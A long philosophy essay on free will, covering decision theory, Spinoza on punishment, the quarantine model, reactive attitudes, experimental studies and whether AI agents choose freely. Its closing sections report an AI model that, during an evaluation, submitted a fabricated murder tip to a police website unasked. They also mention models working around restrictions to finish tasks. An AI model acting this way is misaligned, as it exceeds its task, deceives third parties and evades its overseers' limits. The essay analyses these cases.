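Sandgren and Williamson answer Suzie's case by keeping Lewis's counterfactuals but ignoring some of them. They imagine Simone, who is 99% sure that the past was in a certain state, H. A bet on H would win her a car if H is true and lose her $10 if it is false. But she knows that if H is true, the laws determine that she will refuse the bet. It may be true that she would win the car if she accepted, but only because something would then break the actual laws. Sandgren and Williamson consider it wishful thinking to accept for that reason.

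They therefore tell people to give no weight to any outcome that they are certain would require breaking the laws. For Suzie, that leaves a loss of $1 from Bet 1 and a gain of $1 from Bet 2. The rule has no effect in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, because no outcome there would have to break a law, so they still recommend taking both boxes. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that their theory always recommends this.

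Kment shows that the rule ignores too little. Suppose that yesterday, while Suzie was away, someone tossed a coin with a 60% chance of landing tails. Let P be the proposition that the past and the laws determine that she lowers her hand now. Raising her hand wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Lowering it wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. If she raises it, P is false, so she wins only on heads, a 40% chance. If she lowers it, P is true, so she wins on tails, a 60% chance. But she could win or lose either way without anything breaking a law, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule excludes no outcome, and their theory tells her to raise her hand.

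Kment proposes another change to the decision rule, which is that people should assess each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts their decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. Bet 1 is compatible with those facts only if P is false, so Suzie should expect it to lose. The rule also gives the right answers about the coin and the bet on the laws.

In Newcomb's problem, Kment's rule can recommend different choices depending on whether you are certain that your choice is determined. Suppose you think the predictor is 99% reliable and the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. If you are certain that the past and the laws leave your choice open, even if they make one option 99.99% likely, the rule values taking both boxes at $501,000 and taking one at $500,000. If you are certain that they determine your choice, it values taking both at $11,000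 and taking one at $990,000. Critics find it hard to believe that the last hundredth of a percentage point could matter so much. Kment answers that this difference changes what you should assume about the opaque box when you assess each option. If he is right, people who accept determinism can deliberate, but they should sometimes reach different decisions from people who reject it.

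## The man bitten by a mad dog: blame and punishment without free will

In July 1675, while Spinoza was preparing to publish the *Ethics*, Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society, asked him to leave out anything that might seem to weaken the practice of religious virtue. Spinoza asked which of his doctrines could do that. Oldenburg's answer began an argument, lasting into February 1676, about whether people are to blame for what they couldn't help doing.

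### Clay in the potter's hands

In Letter 74 of Spinoza's *Correspondence* (2014 edition), Oldenburg writes that readers are most distressed because Spinoza seems to attribute everything people do to a "fatal necessity". If so, they say, rewards and punishments are useless. They also think that necessity excuses, so everyone would be excusable in the sight of God.

Spinoza answers the complaint about usefulness well. The harm that comes from evil actions is just as frightening if it follows necessarily, and hope and fear still move people. The threat of prison can be one of the causes that keep a man from stealing, just as calling a doctor can be one of the causes of a recovery.

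Spinoza has more trouble with excuses. He says that people are inexcusable before God only because they are in God's power, and borrows Saint Paul's image of clay that a potter makes into some vessels for honour and others for dishonour. Oldenburg thinks the image supports the opposite conclusion. If people are clay, they can tell God that his irresistible power made them act as they did, and ask how it is just to punish them.

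In Letter 78, Spinoza explains that he meant only that nobody can complain of having a weak nature, just as a circle can't complain that God didn't give it the properties of a sphere. He now grants that people who do wrong from necessity may be excusable. He agrees it follows that God doesn't become angry with them, but not that they should all enjoy blessedness, which for him is the knowledge and love of God. He compares them to a horse, which can't be blamed for not being a man but still isn't one. Someone who has gone mad from a dog's bite is also excusable, yet is "rightly suffocated".

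The man presumably has rabies, which is almost always fatal once symptoms appear and can make its victims violent. Spinoza doesn't say why it is right to kill him. But he had already told Tschirnhaus that wicked people are no less harmful, and no less to be feared, when they are wicked from necessity. The man with rabies is likewise dangerous even though he isn't to blame.

Oldenburg's reply treats the example as if it were about a mad dog, but it adds a condition that Spinoza left out. Killing the dog would be cruel, he says, if it weren't necessary to protect other animals and people from its bite. He also thought it very cruel for God to torment people for sins they couldn't avoid. That is a serious objection if God decides whom to punish, but Spinoza's God makes no such decisions, and the wicked suffer only what follows from being as they are. Human judges, however, do decide whom to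 punish, and they need a reason to make an excusable person suffer.

### Punishment without hatred

The traditional reason for punishment is basic desert, the idea that wrongdoers deserve punishment simply for what they did. Immanuel Kant illustrated this in 1797 with an island whose people agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. He wrote that they would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison, even though the execution would not deter or protect anyone.

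Spinoza rejects this kind of desert. In the appendix to part 1 of the *Ethics*, he writes that people have notions of praise and blame, sin and merit, because they think they are free. He also rejects indignation, which he defines as hatred towards someone who has harmed another, because he thinks hatred can never be good.

But Spinoza keeps law and punishment. He defines law in human affairs as a principle of living that people prescribe to themselves or others for some end. The end of human law is to protect life and the state. In part 4 of the *Ethics*, he describes a judge who condemns a guilty man to death out of concern for the public welfare, without hatred or anger, and says reason alone guides such a judge. He also allows for reform, since a thief can learn to understand his passions as anyone else can.

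The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Spinoza's view is something like a consequentialist theory of responsibility, which justifies reward and punishment by their effects. Such a theory needs limits, because public safety alone could justify hanging shoplifters or convicting an innocent man to frighten the guilty. Spinoza doesn't tell Oldenburg how much harm a state may do to an excusable person to protect everyone else.

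### The quarantine model

Courts today consider whether an offender is likely to reform, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the main justification for imprisonment is still that offenders deserve it. People have long challenged this justification. *Free will beyond confusion* (Schleim, 2026) describes an intense nineteenth-century debate about free will in the German-speaking countries, which included calls for a new criminal law. Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, who both deny that anyone has basic desert, have developed the best-known recent proposal for a criminal justice system that doesn't rely on it.

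They start from infectious disease. A woman who has caught Ebola did nothing to deserve isolation, but health authorities may isolate her to protect other people. If that is permissible, the state may also detain a dangerous offender who isn't to blame for being dangerous. Caruso says that the state may limit someone's liberty in this way only if three conditions hold:

- The limit falls under the right to defend oneself and others from harm.
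- It is in proportion to the danger that the person poses.
- It is the least restrictive measure that will protect people.

Under this comparison, the state also has duties towards those it detains. A hospital that isolates a patient has to treat her, can't make her more miserable than isolation requires, and must let her go once she is no longer infectious. Caruso adds that public health depends mainly on prevention, so a state that takes the comparison seriously would spend much more on reducing the causes of crime, such as poverty and untreated mental illness.

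Suppose the police arrest Professor Plum for murdering White. The court asks what he is likely to do next, not what he deserves. He often puts selfish reasons first, and he has killed when it was to his advantage, so he may well kill again. If an electronic tag wouldn't stop him, the state may lock him up, but it has no reason to take away his books or visitors. Staff can try to change how he reasons about other people, since his deliberation responds to reasons. The court reviews his case regularly. As he becomes less dangerous, he moves to an open prison, then to supervision at home, and eventually goes free.

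Spinoza held that the man with rabies is rightly suffocated, but under the model, suffocating him fails the third condition because a locked room would protect everyone from him.

The quarantine model gives a stranger result if Plum killed White for an inheritance and will never again have so much to gain from a murder. He may then be no more dangerous than his neighbours, so the model offers little reason to detain him, even though releasing him might encourage others to kill for an inheritance. Pereboom points out that detaining dangerous people also deters others, but this doesn't justify detaining a murderer who is no longer dangerous. Pereboom has also defended limited penalties for the sake of deterrence. These need a further justification because, unlike quarantine, they harm one person partly to influence others.

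### Objections to quarantine

Health authorities isolate carriers before they have infected anyone, so the model seems to allow the state to detain people who have committed no crime. Pereboom accepts this in extreme cases. If a man had unknowingly taken a drug that was almost certain to make him kill someone within a week, and nothing else would stop him, it would be reasonable to lock him up for the week.

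Ordinary predictions of violence are much less reliable. Suppose 100 people in a city of 100,000 will commit a serious violent crime, and a test identifies 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 90 + 4,995 = 5,085 people, fewer than 2% of whom will commit such a crime. This is a good reason not to detain people based on the test, but it would no longer apply if the test became nearly perfect. A believer in desert could still object that these people have done nothing wrong. Pereboom and Caruso would have to rely on the value of liberty and on finding something less restrictive than detention.

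Another worry is that quarantine might never end. A deserved sentence ends once the offender has served it, but quarantine lasts as long as he is dangerous. Caruso replies that most offenders aren't dangerous enough to detain. Even if a compulsive shoplifter is certain to steal again, the harm is too small to justify locking her up for years. To go on detaining a violent offender, the state would have to keep showing that he is still a threat. Many legal systems already impose life sentences, often without later reviewing whether the prisoner is still dangerous. Still, a man who committed a fairly minor assault could be detained longer under quarantine than under a fixed sentence, especially if the people assessing him were overcautious.

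Saul Smilansky argues that the model would also be absurdly expensive. He says that if detainees don't deserve to suffer, the state must compensate them by making their detention as pleasant as possible. Prisons would then be as comfortable as good hotels and, he argues, would no longer deter anyone. Defenders of the model answer that we owe people in quarantine decent treatment, not luxury. Most people would also dislike losing their liberty, even in a comfortable building.

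Herbert Morris raised a different objection in 1968. He argued that wrongdoers have a right to be punished, because punishment treats them as having chosen what they did, while therapy treats their behaviour as a symptom. The comparison with disease invites this objection, because a disease can't be reasoned with. But Pereboom doesn't deny that offenders can reason. On his view, we can tell Plum that he did wrong, ask him to explain himself and expect him to change. That treats him as a person, and it isn't obvious that making him suffer for its own sake would show him more respect.

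### Resentment and gratitude

P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, thought that a purely practical view of punishment leaves out something vital. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he compares someone who treads on your hand by accident with someone who does it out of contempt. It may hurt just as much either way, but you will resent only the person who did it out of contempt. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings "reactive attitudes". They are responses to the good or ill will that other people show us, and he thought ordinary human relationships involved them at every point.

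We suspend attitudes like resentment for particular reasons. Some excuses concern the act. A man who trod on your hand may have slipped or not seen it. He is still someone you could resent, but he showed you no ill will on this occasion. Other excuses concern the person, who may be a small child or severely deluded. We then tend to adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train the person. Most people would think of the man with rabies this way.

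Strawson denied that determinism could give us a reason to suspend the reactive attitudes towards everyone. Determinism doesn't imply that nobody ever acts from ill will, or that everyone is deranged or immature, and he thought it would be self-contradictory to say that everyone is abnormal. He also doubted that people could live with only the objective attitude. If they could choose to, he said, the rational choice would depend on what human life would gain or lose by it, not on whether determinism is true.

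Experiments by Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) suggest that ordinary blame works somewhat as Strawson described. People's moral judgments changed a great deal when the researchers varied how much capacity to choose a particular person seemed to have, but not when they varied people's general belief in free will.

A sceptic can reply that people may be wrong to treat determinism as irrelevant to blame. Pereboom designed the cases of Professor Plum partly to answer Strawson. Plum shows White ill will and isn't deranged, but Pereboom thinks we should excuse him when neuroscientists press the button, because causes beyond his control determine his decision. If Pereboom is right, our practice of excusing people commits us to excusing everyone in a deterministic world. Strawson's defenders can answer that ill will is enough for blame, wherever it came from, but then they have to blame Plum even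 when the neuroscientists press the button.

Pereboom also thinks people who reject basic desert would have to give up less than Strawson feared. In his view, resentment and indignation presuppose basic desert, but love, sorrow and disappointment don't. Suppose a teenager is cruel to his mother. She can feel hurt, tell him so and insist that he stop, without believing that he deserves to suffer. Gratitude is harder to keep, because thanking someone seems to give them credit, but a large part of gratitude may be joy at the person's kindness. Strawson didn't show that people who give up resentment must treat each other only as problems to manage, and it is easier to imagine a good family without resentment than one whose members treat each other that way.

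Spinoza thought a belief in necessity would weaken hatred. According to part 3 of the *Ethics*, we hate a thing more if we imagine it to be free than if we imagine it to be necessary, because we see a free thing as the only cause of our pain. In a Rationale Magazine article (2026), researchers report an experiment that fits this. People who read arguments against free will were more forgiving of someone who had wronged them and felt significantly less hatred, but they still said this person was responsible and at fault. The researchers also surveyed 8,917 people in 44 countries and say the results support their experiments, although a survey can't easily show what causes what.

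### Judging people in Universe A

If ordinary people already regard determinism as an excuse, Strawson was wrong about the practice he was defending. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, tested whether they do, using students at the University of Utah. They described a Universe A, in which everything, including every decision, is completely caused by what happened before it, and a Universe B, in which human decisions are the only exception. More than 90% of the students thought our universe was more like B.

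Some students then answered whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Others read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house and kills his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72% said he was fully morally responsible. With a shorter version of the story, 50% said so, still far more than the 14% who thought responsibility was possible in the abstract.

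Nichols and Knobe suspected that emotion made the difference. In another experiment, students read about either a serial rapist or a man who habitually cheats on his taxes. In Universe A, most of those who read about the rapist said he could be fully responsible, but most of those who read about the tax cheat said he couldn't. In Universe B, most students in both groups said the man could be. Nichols and Knobe tentatively concluded that people have an incompatibilist theory of responsibility but that strong feelings distort how they apply it. They acknowledge that someone sympathetic to Strawson could instead say that such feelings are part of people's normal ability to judge responsibility, which the abstract question bypasses.

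The groups were small, with only 41 people in the comparison between the short story and the abstract question. Later work also casts doubt on the emotional explanation. *Forget the Folk* cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies that concluded that emotional reactions may have little effect on compatibilist answers.

Another difficulty is that participants may not be thinking about determinism at all. *One more time* explains that some confuse it with bypassing, the idea that people's beliefs and desires make no difference to what they do. Their answers look incompatibilist but are really about bypassing. Others read indeterminism into the story and assume that a person in Universe A could still have decided differently with everything beforehand exactly the same. Their answers look compatibilist because they are not imagining a deterministic universe.

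*Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension?* reports people's judgments before and after researchers excluded participants who seemed to have misunderstood the story. At first, 66% of 262 participants attributed free will to a person whose actions were determined, and more than 80% attributed blame or praise. After the exclusions, more than half still attributed free will, and around 80% attributed responsibility. This is fairly good evidence that many people blame determined agents even when they understand the story. But it doesn't establish a settled popular theory, and Lam and Yeung's review of 36 studies with 10,176 participants, *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (2025), found the results on determinism inconclusive.

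### Whether disbelief leads to cheating

Oldenburg also worried that Spinoza's doctrine would make people behave worse. In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published two experiments that seemed to support him. In the first, 30 students read one of two passages by Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA. Some read his claim that scientists now regard free will as an illusion, and the others read a passage on another subject. They then did mental arithmetic on a computer. The experimenter told them that a fault would make the answers appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar. Those who had read that free will is an illusion let the answers appear more often.

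In the second experiment, students marked their own tests and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. According to ISSEP's *Belief in Free Will*, those who had read deterministic statements cheated more than those who had read neutral statements or statements in favour of free will. The page also describes 2009 experiments by Roy Baumeister and two colleagues, in which similar reading made people more aggressive and less likely to help others.

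Later studies have not replicated the result on cheating. A 2015 replication of the first experiment, with 58 participants, found no effect. In 2020 Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues tried again with 621 participants, using both the original materials and an easier-to-understand version. The passages changed neither people's belief in free will nor how much they cheated. A 2022 meta-analysis by Oliver Genschow and colleagues combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Arguments against free will slightly weakened belief in it, but after correcting for small samples and unpublished results, the researchers found little evidence of any further effect on behaviour or attitudes.

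Even the change in belief may not last. Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026), in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, tested people again some time after they had read such a text. In one experiment, they kept participants from connecting the later questions with the reading, so that nobody would give the answers the researchers seemed to want. In that experiment, the text had no detectable effect over time.

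These findings remove most of the experimental support for Oldenburg's fear. They don't show that disbelief in free will is harmless, though, because most of the experiments barely changed what people believed. For the same reason, it is hard to know how much less hatred people would feel if they came to agree with Spinoza.

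## A software agent: can an artificial system choose freely?

In van Inwagen's story about Alice, God returns the universe to an earlier state and lets it run again. Engineers can do something similar with a computer program, which makes software a useful test for theories of free will. In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) argues that some programs already have a kind of free will. One of his two main examples is Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft.

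### How Voyager works

Minecraft players explore a landscape of blocks, dig up materials and turn them into tools. Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, who introduced Voyager in 2023, built it around GPT-4, a language model from the company OpenAI. A language model only takes in text and continues it, so Wang's team surrounded GPT-4 with ordinary software that repeats a loop:

1. Goal: The software sends GPT-4 a description of the player's surroundings and possessions, and asks for a suitable next task. If the player has a wooden pickaxe and some stone, the answer may be to make a stone pickaxe.
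2. Plan: GPT-4 writes a short program for the task, building on programs that worked for earlier tasks.
3. Action: The program runs and moves the player around the game.
4. Feedback: The software sends GPT-4 any error messages and reports from the game, for instance that the player needs two more planks. GPT-4 corrects the program, and the software runs it again.

When the results show that the task is complete, the software saves the program in a library for later use. After four failed attempts, it requests a different task.

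People wrote Voyager's overall aim, "discovering as many diverse things as possible" (*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, 2023), but no person chooses its individual tasks. Voyager can solve new tasks without human intervention, according to *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023).

Engineers call a system like this autonomous. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* defines an autonomous machine as one that can act without outside supervision or control, such as a self-driving car. A thermostat is also autonomous in this sense, so we can't infer from the label whether a system has free will.

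### Running it again

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token a score. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the only candidates are "stone", with a score of 2, and "iron", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "stone" has a 73% chance. At 0.5 it has an 88% chance, and at 0.1 it is almost certain.

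The software then picks a token using a number that usually comes from a fixed calculation rather than from chance. The calculation starts from another number, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same series. So engineers can make the agent repeat a run exactly if they keep the seed, the inputs and the computing environment the same. This takes some care in practice because computers round numbers off, so adding them in a different order can change a score slightly, and a company that serves many customers at once may not add them in the same order every time.

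An exact repetition shows that the run was deterministic. Given the program and all its inputs, Voyager was always going to make the stone pickaxe. If determinism is true, van Inwagen's judge is in the same position. An incompatibilist will conclude that Voyager had no free choice, but would say the same about the judge. A compatibilist who thinks the judge could have raised his hand has no reason to think differently about Voyager just because engineers can replay what it did. Under determinism, a person would also repeat her actions if she and her surroundings were restored exactly.

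Suppose the engineers take their random numbers from a device that detects radioactive decay. If radioactive decay is undetermined, the past and the laws no longer fix which task comes next, and nobody can be sure of repeating a run. But the probabilities and everything else about how Voyager works stay the same. It would be strange if the new device had made Voyager free. Mele compared an undetermined decision to the spin of a tiny roulette wheel in the agent's head, and the decay detector plays the same role in Voyager.

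Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for every step except proposing tasks, where they used 0.1 to get more variety. Most of Voyager's built-in chance therefore affected which tasks it proposed, not how it carried them out. This is a little like Mele's suggestion that chance might affect only which thoughts come to mind. Kane, however, thinks an undetermined choice is free only if it settles a conflict between things the agent is trying to do, and we can't tell from added randomness whether Voyager is trying to do anything.

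*Free will as structured unpredictability* defines free will as a capacity for choice that goes beyond deterministic prediction without being merely random. List denies that free choices have to be unpredictable. He doesn't like alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses it.

### List's test

In List's view, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

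- Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

List applies the same conditions to people. A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets them, and a sleepwalker doesn't. He judges whether a machine meets them by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to think so. He takes this method from Dennett, who used the term "the intentional stance" for explaining something by treating it as having beliefs and desires. For Dennett, anything we can usefully predict in this way is an intentional system by definition. List treats a successful explanation only as evidence, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

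Voyager seems to meet the first condition. The list of what the player is carrying functions as a belief, and the current task as a desire. Someone who knows both can predict roughly what Voyager will do next without looking at the calculations inside GPT-4.

List relies on his distinction between levels to meet the second condition. Given the same possessions, surroundings and aim, different seeds can lead to different tasks, so Voyager has several options at the level of agency. The objection about the woman ordering tea applies here too, because only one task could have come next with the actual seed.

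The third condition requires two counterfactuals to be true. Voyager would not have made a stone pickaxe without the goal of making one, and it would have made one in similar circumstances with that goal. Such claims are hard to test on a person, but an engineer can give Voyager a different task and run it again.

List excludes thermostats and chess programs because we can explain them at least as well, and more simply, without mentioning choice. One could say that a thermostat turns on the heating because it "believes" the room is too cold, but in an old thermostat, a metal strip simply bends as it cools and closes a switch. A chess program seems to have a goal and options, but we can explain its moves by a rule that takes it from each position to the next.

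List's case for excluding the chess program is weaker. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so nobody could write out the program's rule position by position. Stated briefly, the rule is that the program compares the legal moves and picks the one with the highest score, which again sounds like a choice. List mentions this difficulty in a footnote. He also can't exclude the chess program merely because a mathematical rule describes it, since one also describes how GPT-4 gets from any text to the probabilities of the next token. Perhaps he should say that the chess program has a very small amount of free will, since he allows that free will may come in degrees.

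Martela uses the same three conditions. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he thinks both Voyager and a fictional killer drone called Spitenik meet them. But he claims only that they have "functional" free will, meaning that we can't understand what they do without assuming they make choices. He distinguishes this from "physical" free will and doesn't claim that either system is conscious.

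List is more cautious about current systems, since his main aim is to provide a test. But he rejects Martela's distinction because it makes functional free will sound second-rate. List thinks free will exists only at the level of agency, so in his view there is no separate physical kind that Voyager could lack. If Voyager passes List's test, it has free will in the same sense as a person, though perhaps much less of it. This makes it more important to know whether the test is too easy to pass.

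List separates free will from consciousness. He thinks a system could choose and control its actions without experiencing anything, and vice versa. He also thinks free will isn't enough for moral responsibility, which also requires the ability to think about right and wrong. Great apes probably have free will by his definition, but we don't hold them morally responsible. Pereboom could therefore accept everything List says about machines and still deny that anyone, human or artificial, deserves blame.

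### Whether anyone is there to choose

The first condition is the easiest to dispute. Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021 because the models produce text that fits statistical patterns. A model may also answer a question differently when someone rewords it, which suggests that it has no settled belief on the subject.

List replies with an argument from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Training rewards a model only for predicting text, but an accurate picture of the world may help it do that, just as it helps a person travel from Prague to Toronto. If so, training could produce something like beliefs as a by-product. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found individual units inside language models that tracked places and dates. This is evidence that the models represent the world, but a map also represents the world without having beliefs.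 To count as beliefs, the representations would also have to guide what the system does.

They do guide Voyager, but the surrounding software stores many of them as lines of text outside GPT-4. Some philosophers would accept these as beliefs, since they think a forgetful man's notebook can hold some of his beliefs. Judging from Voyager's behaviour alone is still risky, and *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that we also have to consider how a system works. A recording of an expert's key presses might play one game of Minecraft very well, but it would keep digging even if the tunnel flooded. List's condition of causal control rules out the recording, because nothing in it responds to a goal.

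The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks no algorithm can be a real agent. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2024), he argues that living things have goals of their own because they constantly build and repair themselves, while an algorithm gets its target from someone outside it. He adds that living things face a world full of poorly defined problems, but an algorithm works in a small world where the problems are already well defined.

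This describes Voyager accurately. Minecraft has fixed recipes for every tool, and if the player starves, the game brings it back to life. But the second difference matters less for agents on the open internet, which meet situations their designers never considered. The first difference is harder to dismiss. List points out, following Dennett, that people also consist of mindless parts, but Jaeger is concerned with how the parts maintain one another, not whether each part has a mind. A compatibilist could answer that people can make a goal their own even if they got it from someone else, as a child may take up the violin because of her mother. Jaeger would then have to explain why a system that doesn't maintain itself can't make a goal its own.

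*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts List's conditions as necessary but argues that strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. Voyager can abandon the stone pickaxe after four attempts, but no step in its loop evaluates whether discovering things is worth doing. The paper also argues that revising such goals requires consciousness and emotions like the ones P. F. Strawson described, and that current AI systems have neither. That requirement is less obvious, because Spinoza's judge condemns a man without anger and could presumably change his mind about the purpose of punishment without it too.

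Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, argued in 2018 that machines don't act on their own but take part in "human–robot collaborations" in which people start, supervise and manage what the machine does. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't set off until someone gives it a destination. List replies that a system may have free will while it is choosing and none while it waits for instructions, much as a hibernating animal's agency is dormant. He also imagines a military drone that guards a coast for a long time and responds to threats nobody specified in advance.

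Needing a request doesn't seem to rule out free will. A plumber also comes only when someone calls, and then decides how to stop the leak. But unlike Voyager, the plumber can refuse the job or change careers. Even if List is right that Voyager makes choices, Nyholm gives a good reason to look at the people involved when something goes wrong.

### Designers as manipulators

Suppose a later system meets every condition for agency, including the ability to think about right and wrong. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that it still wouldn't be responsible for what it did, because its designers engineered its values. They rely on Mele's view that responsibility depends partly on how people came to have their values, as in the case of Sally, whose values psychologists replaced overnight.

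But a robot has no earlier values to erase, so it is less like Sally than like Ernie, the man whom the goddess Diana designed. Philosophers disagree about Ernie and will probably disagree about the robot in the same way. Fischer thinks Professor Plum can be responsible even if neuroscientists programmed him at birth, so he could say the same about a robot with the right abilities.

The developers of a language model also know much less than Diana did. They adjust billions of numbers until the model's answers improve, and they can't predict what it will do in every situation. If manipulation excuses Plum because someone planned the murder, this difference matters. Pereboom would say it doesn't, because he thinks the planning is irrelevant.

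In January 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published a constitution that describes the character it wants Claude to have and that it uses in training. Discussing the origin of Claude's values, Anthropic writes that "Everyone's character comes from somewhere", and it hopes that Claude's choices can still be Claude's own. By this it means, at least, that Claude's actions and attitudes would coherently and rationally express who Claude is, and that Claude would endorse them.

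This is a compatibilist idea of sourcehood that resembles Frankfurt's early theory. It faces the same problem, because Plum also endorses the desire that the neuroscientists gave him. Training can produce the endorsement along with the values. A model that has learned to call its values its own will do so whether or not they are, like Spinoza's stone, which is sure that it moves because it wants to. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem when it says that training has shaped Claude's agreement with the constitution, so it doesn't treat that agreement as strong evidence that the constitution is right.

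It would be more informative to find out whether the model can recognise a good reason to reject one of its values and change its behaviour as a result. The constitution invites Claude to disagree with Anthropic, but for now it also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct or retrain it. Claude may therefore find a reason to reject a value and still be unable to act on it without permission. Many employees are in a similar position, though they can usually resign.

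### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for tips about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and named a street it had found on the page. 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the message went to spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic discovered the message on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

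Nobody had asked the model to contact the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), its job was to invent example tasks for random webpages and carry them out. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

The police describe the model as having acted, but they hold the company responsible. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a statement in which they object to "an AI system presenting fabricated information as though it came from a person". But they ask technology companies to prevent this, and they call Anthropic's delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

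Anthropic also describes the model as having acted. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have". That phrase isn't necessarily a criticism of Claude, since we also say that a smoke alarm should not have gone off, and we don't blame the alarm. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it found to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. This explanation doesn't fit the false tip very well, since no rule forbade Claude from submitting forms.

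By List's standards, the model may well have chosen to send the tip. It had a task, it could have picked a different example or left the form unsent, and a clear instruction not to submit forms would probably have changed what it did. Choosing to send the tip wouldn't make the model a liar, because a liar wants someone to believe something false, and the model may only have been completing an example. Landymore compares it to an unscrupulous prankster, but a prankster knows there are people to fool, and the model may not have known that.

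Most adults would not need a rule against practising on a murder inquiry, because they would think of the victim's family and the detectives' time. Perhaps Haiku 4.5 can't take such things into account, or it can but failed to this time. A single run doesn't show which. Engineers could run the task a thousand times with different seeds, then again with a sentence about the family added to the page. If the added sentence made false tips much rarer, the model would be responding to something like a moral reason, though it might only have learned that texts about grief call for caution.

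The people involved are easier to judge. Someone at Anthropic set the task, gave the model access to real websites and wrote the incomplete instructions, and the company took ten weeks to notice the result. Andreas Matthias warned in 2004 of a "responsibility gap", where a machine that learns does something its makers could neither predict nor control, so nobody is responsible. That may happen one day, but here the company could have foreseen that a model with no rule against submitting forms might submit one.

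Anthropic responded by changing its training. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company has also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its new monitoring works. Rijo points out that Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents it found or how often they happened. The company's response resembles Pereboom and Caruso's quarantine model, since it restricts what the models can do without implying that they deserve it.

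### Who answers in law

A Neuroscience News summary of Martela's work suggests that autonomy may shift moral accountability from developers to AI agents. California has moved in the opposite direction on legal liability. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a person or company sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

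Suppose detectives had spent a month on the false tip and Philadelphia had sued under California law. AB 316 would have barred Anthropic from arguing in its defense that Claude acted on its own. But the city would still have had to prove its case, and Anthropic could still have argued, for instance, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly at fault.

The law uses "autonomously" in the engineer's sense, so a court doesn't have to decide whether Claude has free will. Even if Claude did, that might not matter. Employers often have to pay for harm that their employees cause at work, and this doesn't imply that the employees lack free will.

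Legal personhood is a separate question too. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, and more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. Corporations are already legal persons, so they can own property and be sued. List thinks some corporations also have free will, but courts gave them legal personhood without settling whether they do.

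Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. His warning about responsibility applies whether or not an AI system can choose freely. If Claude were a legal person with no money, a company might try to direct claims to it, and the people harmed would get nothing. Showing that Claude had free will wouldn't excuse the company morally either, just as the neuroscientists who pressed the button are to blame for White's death whether or not Plum is too.
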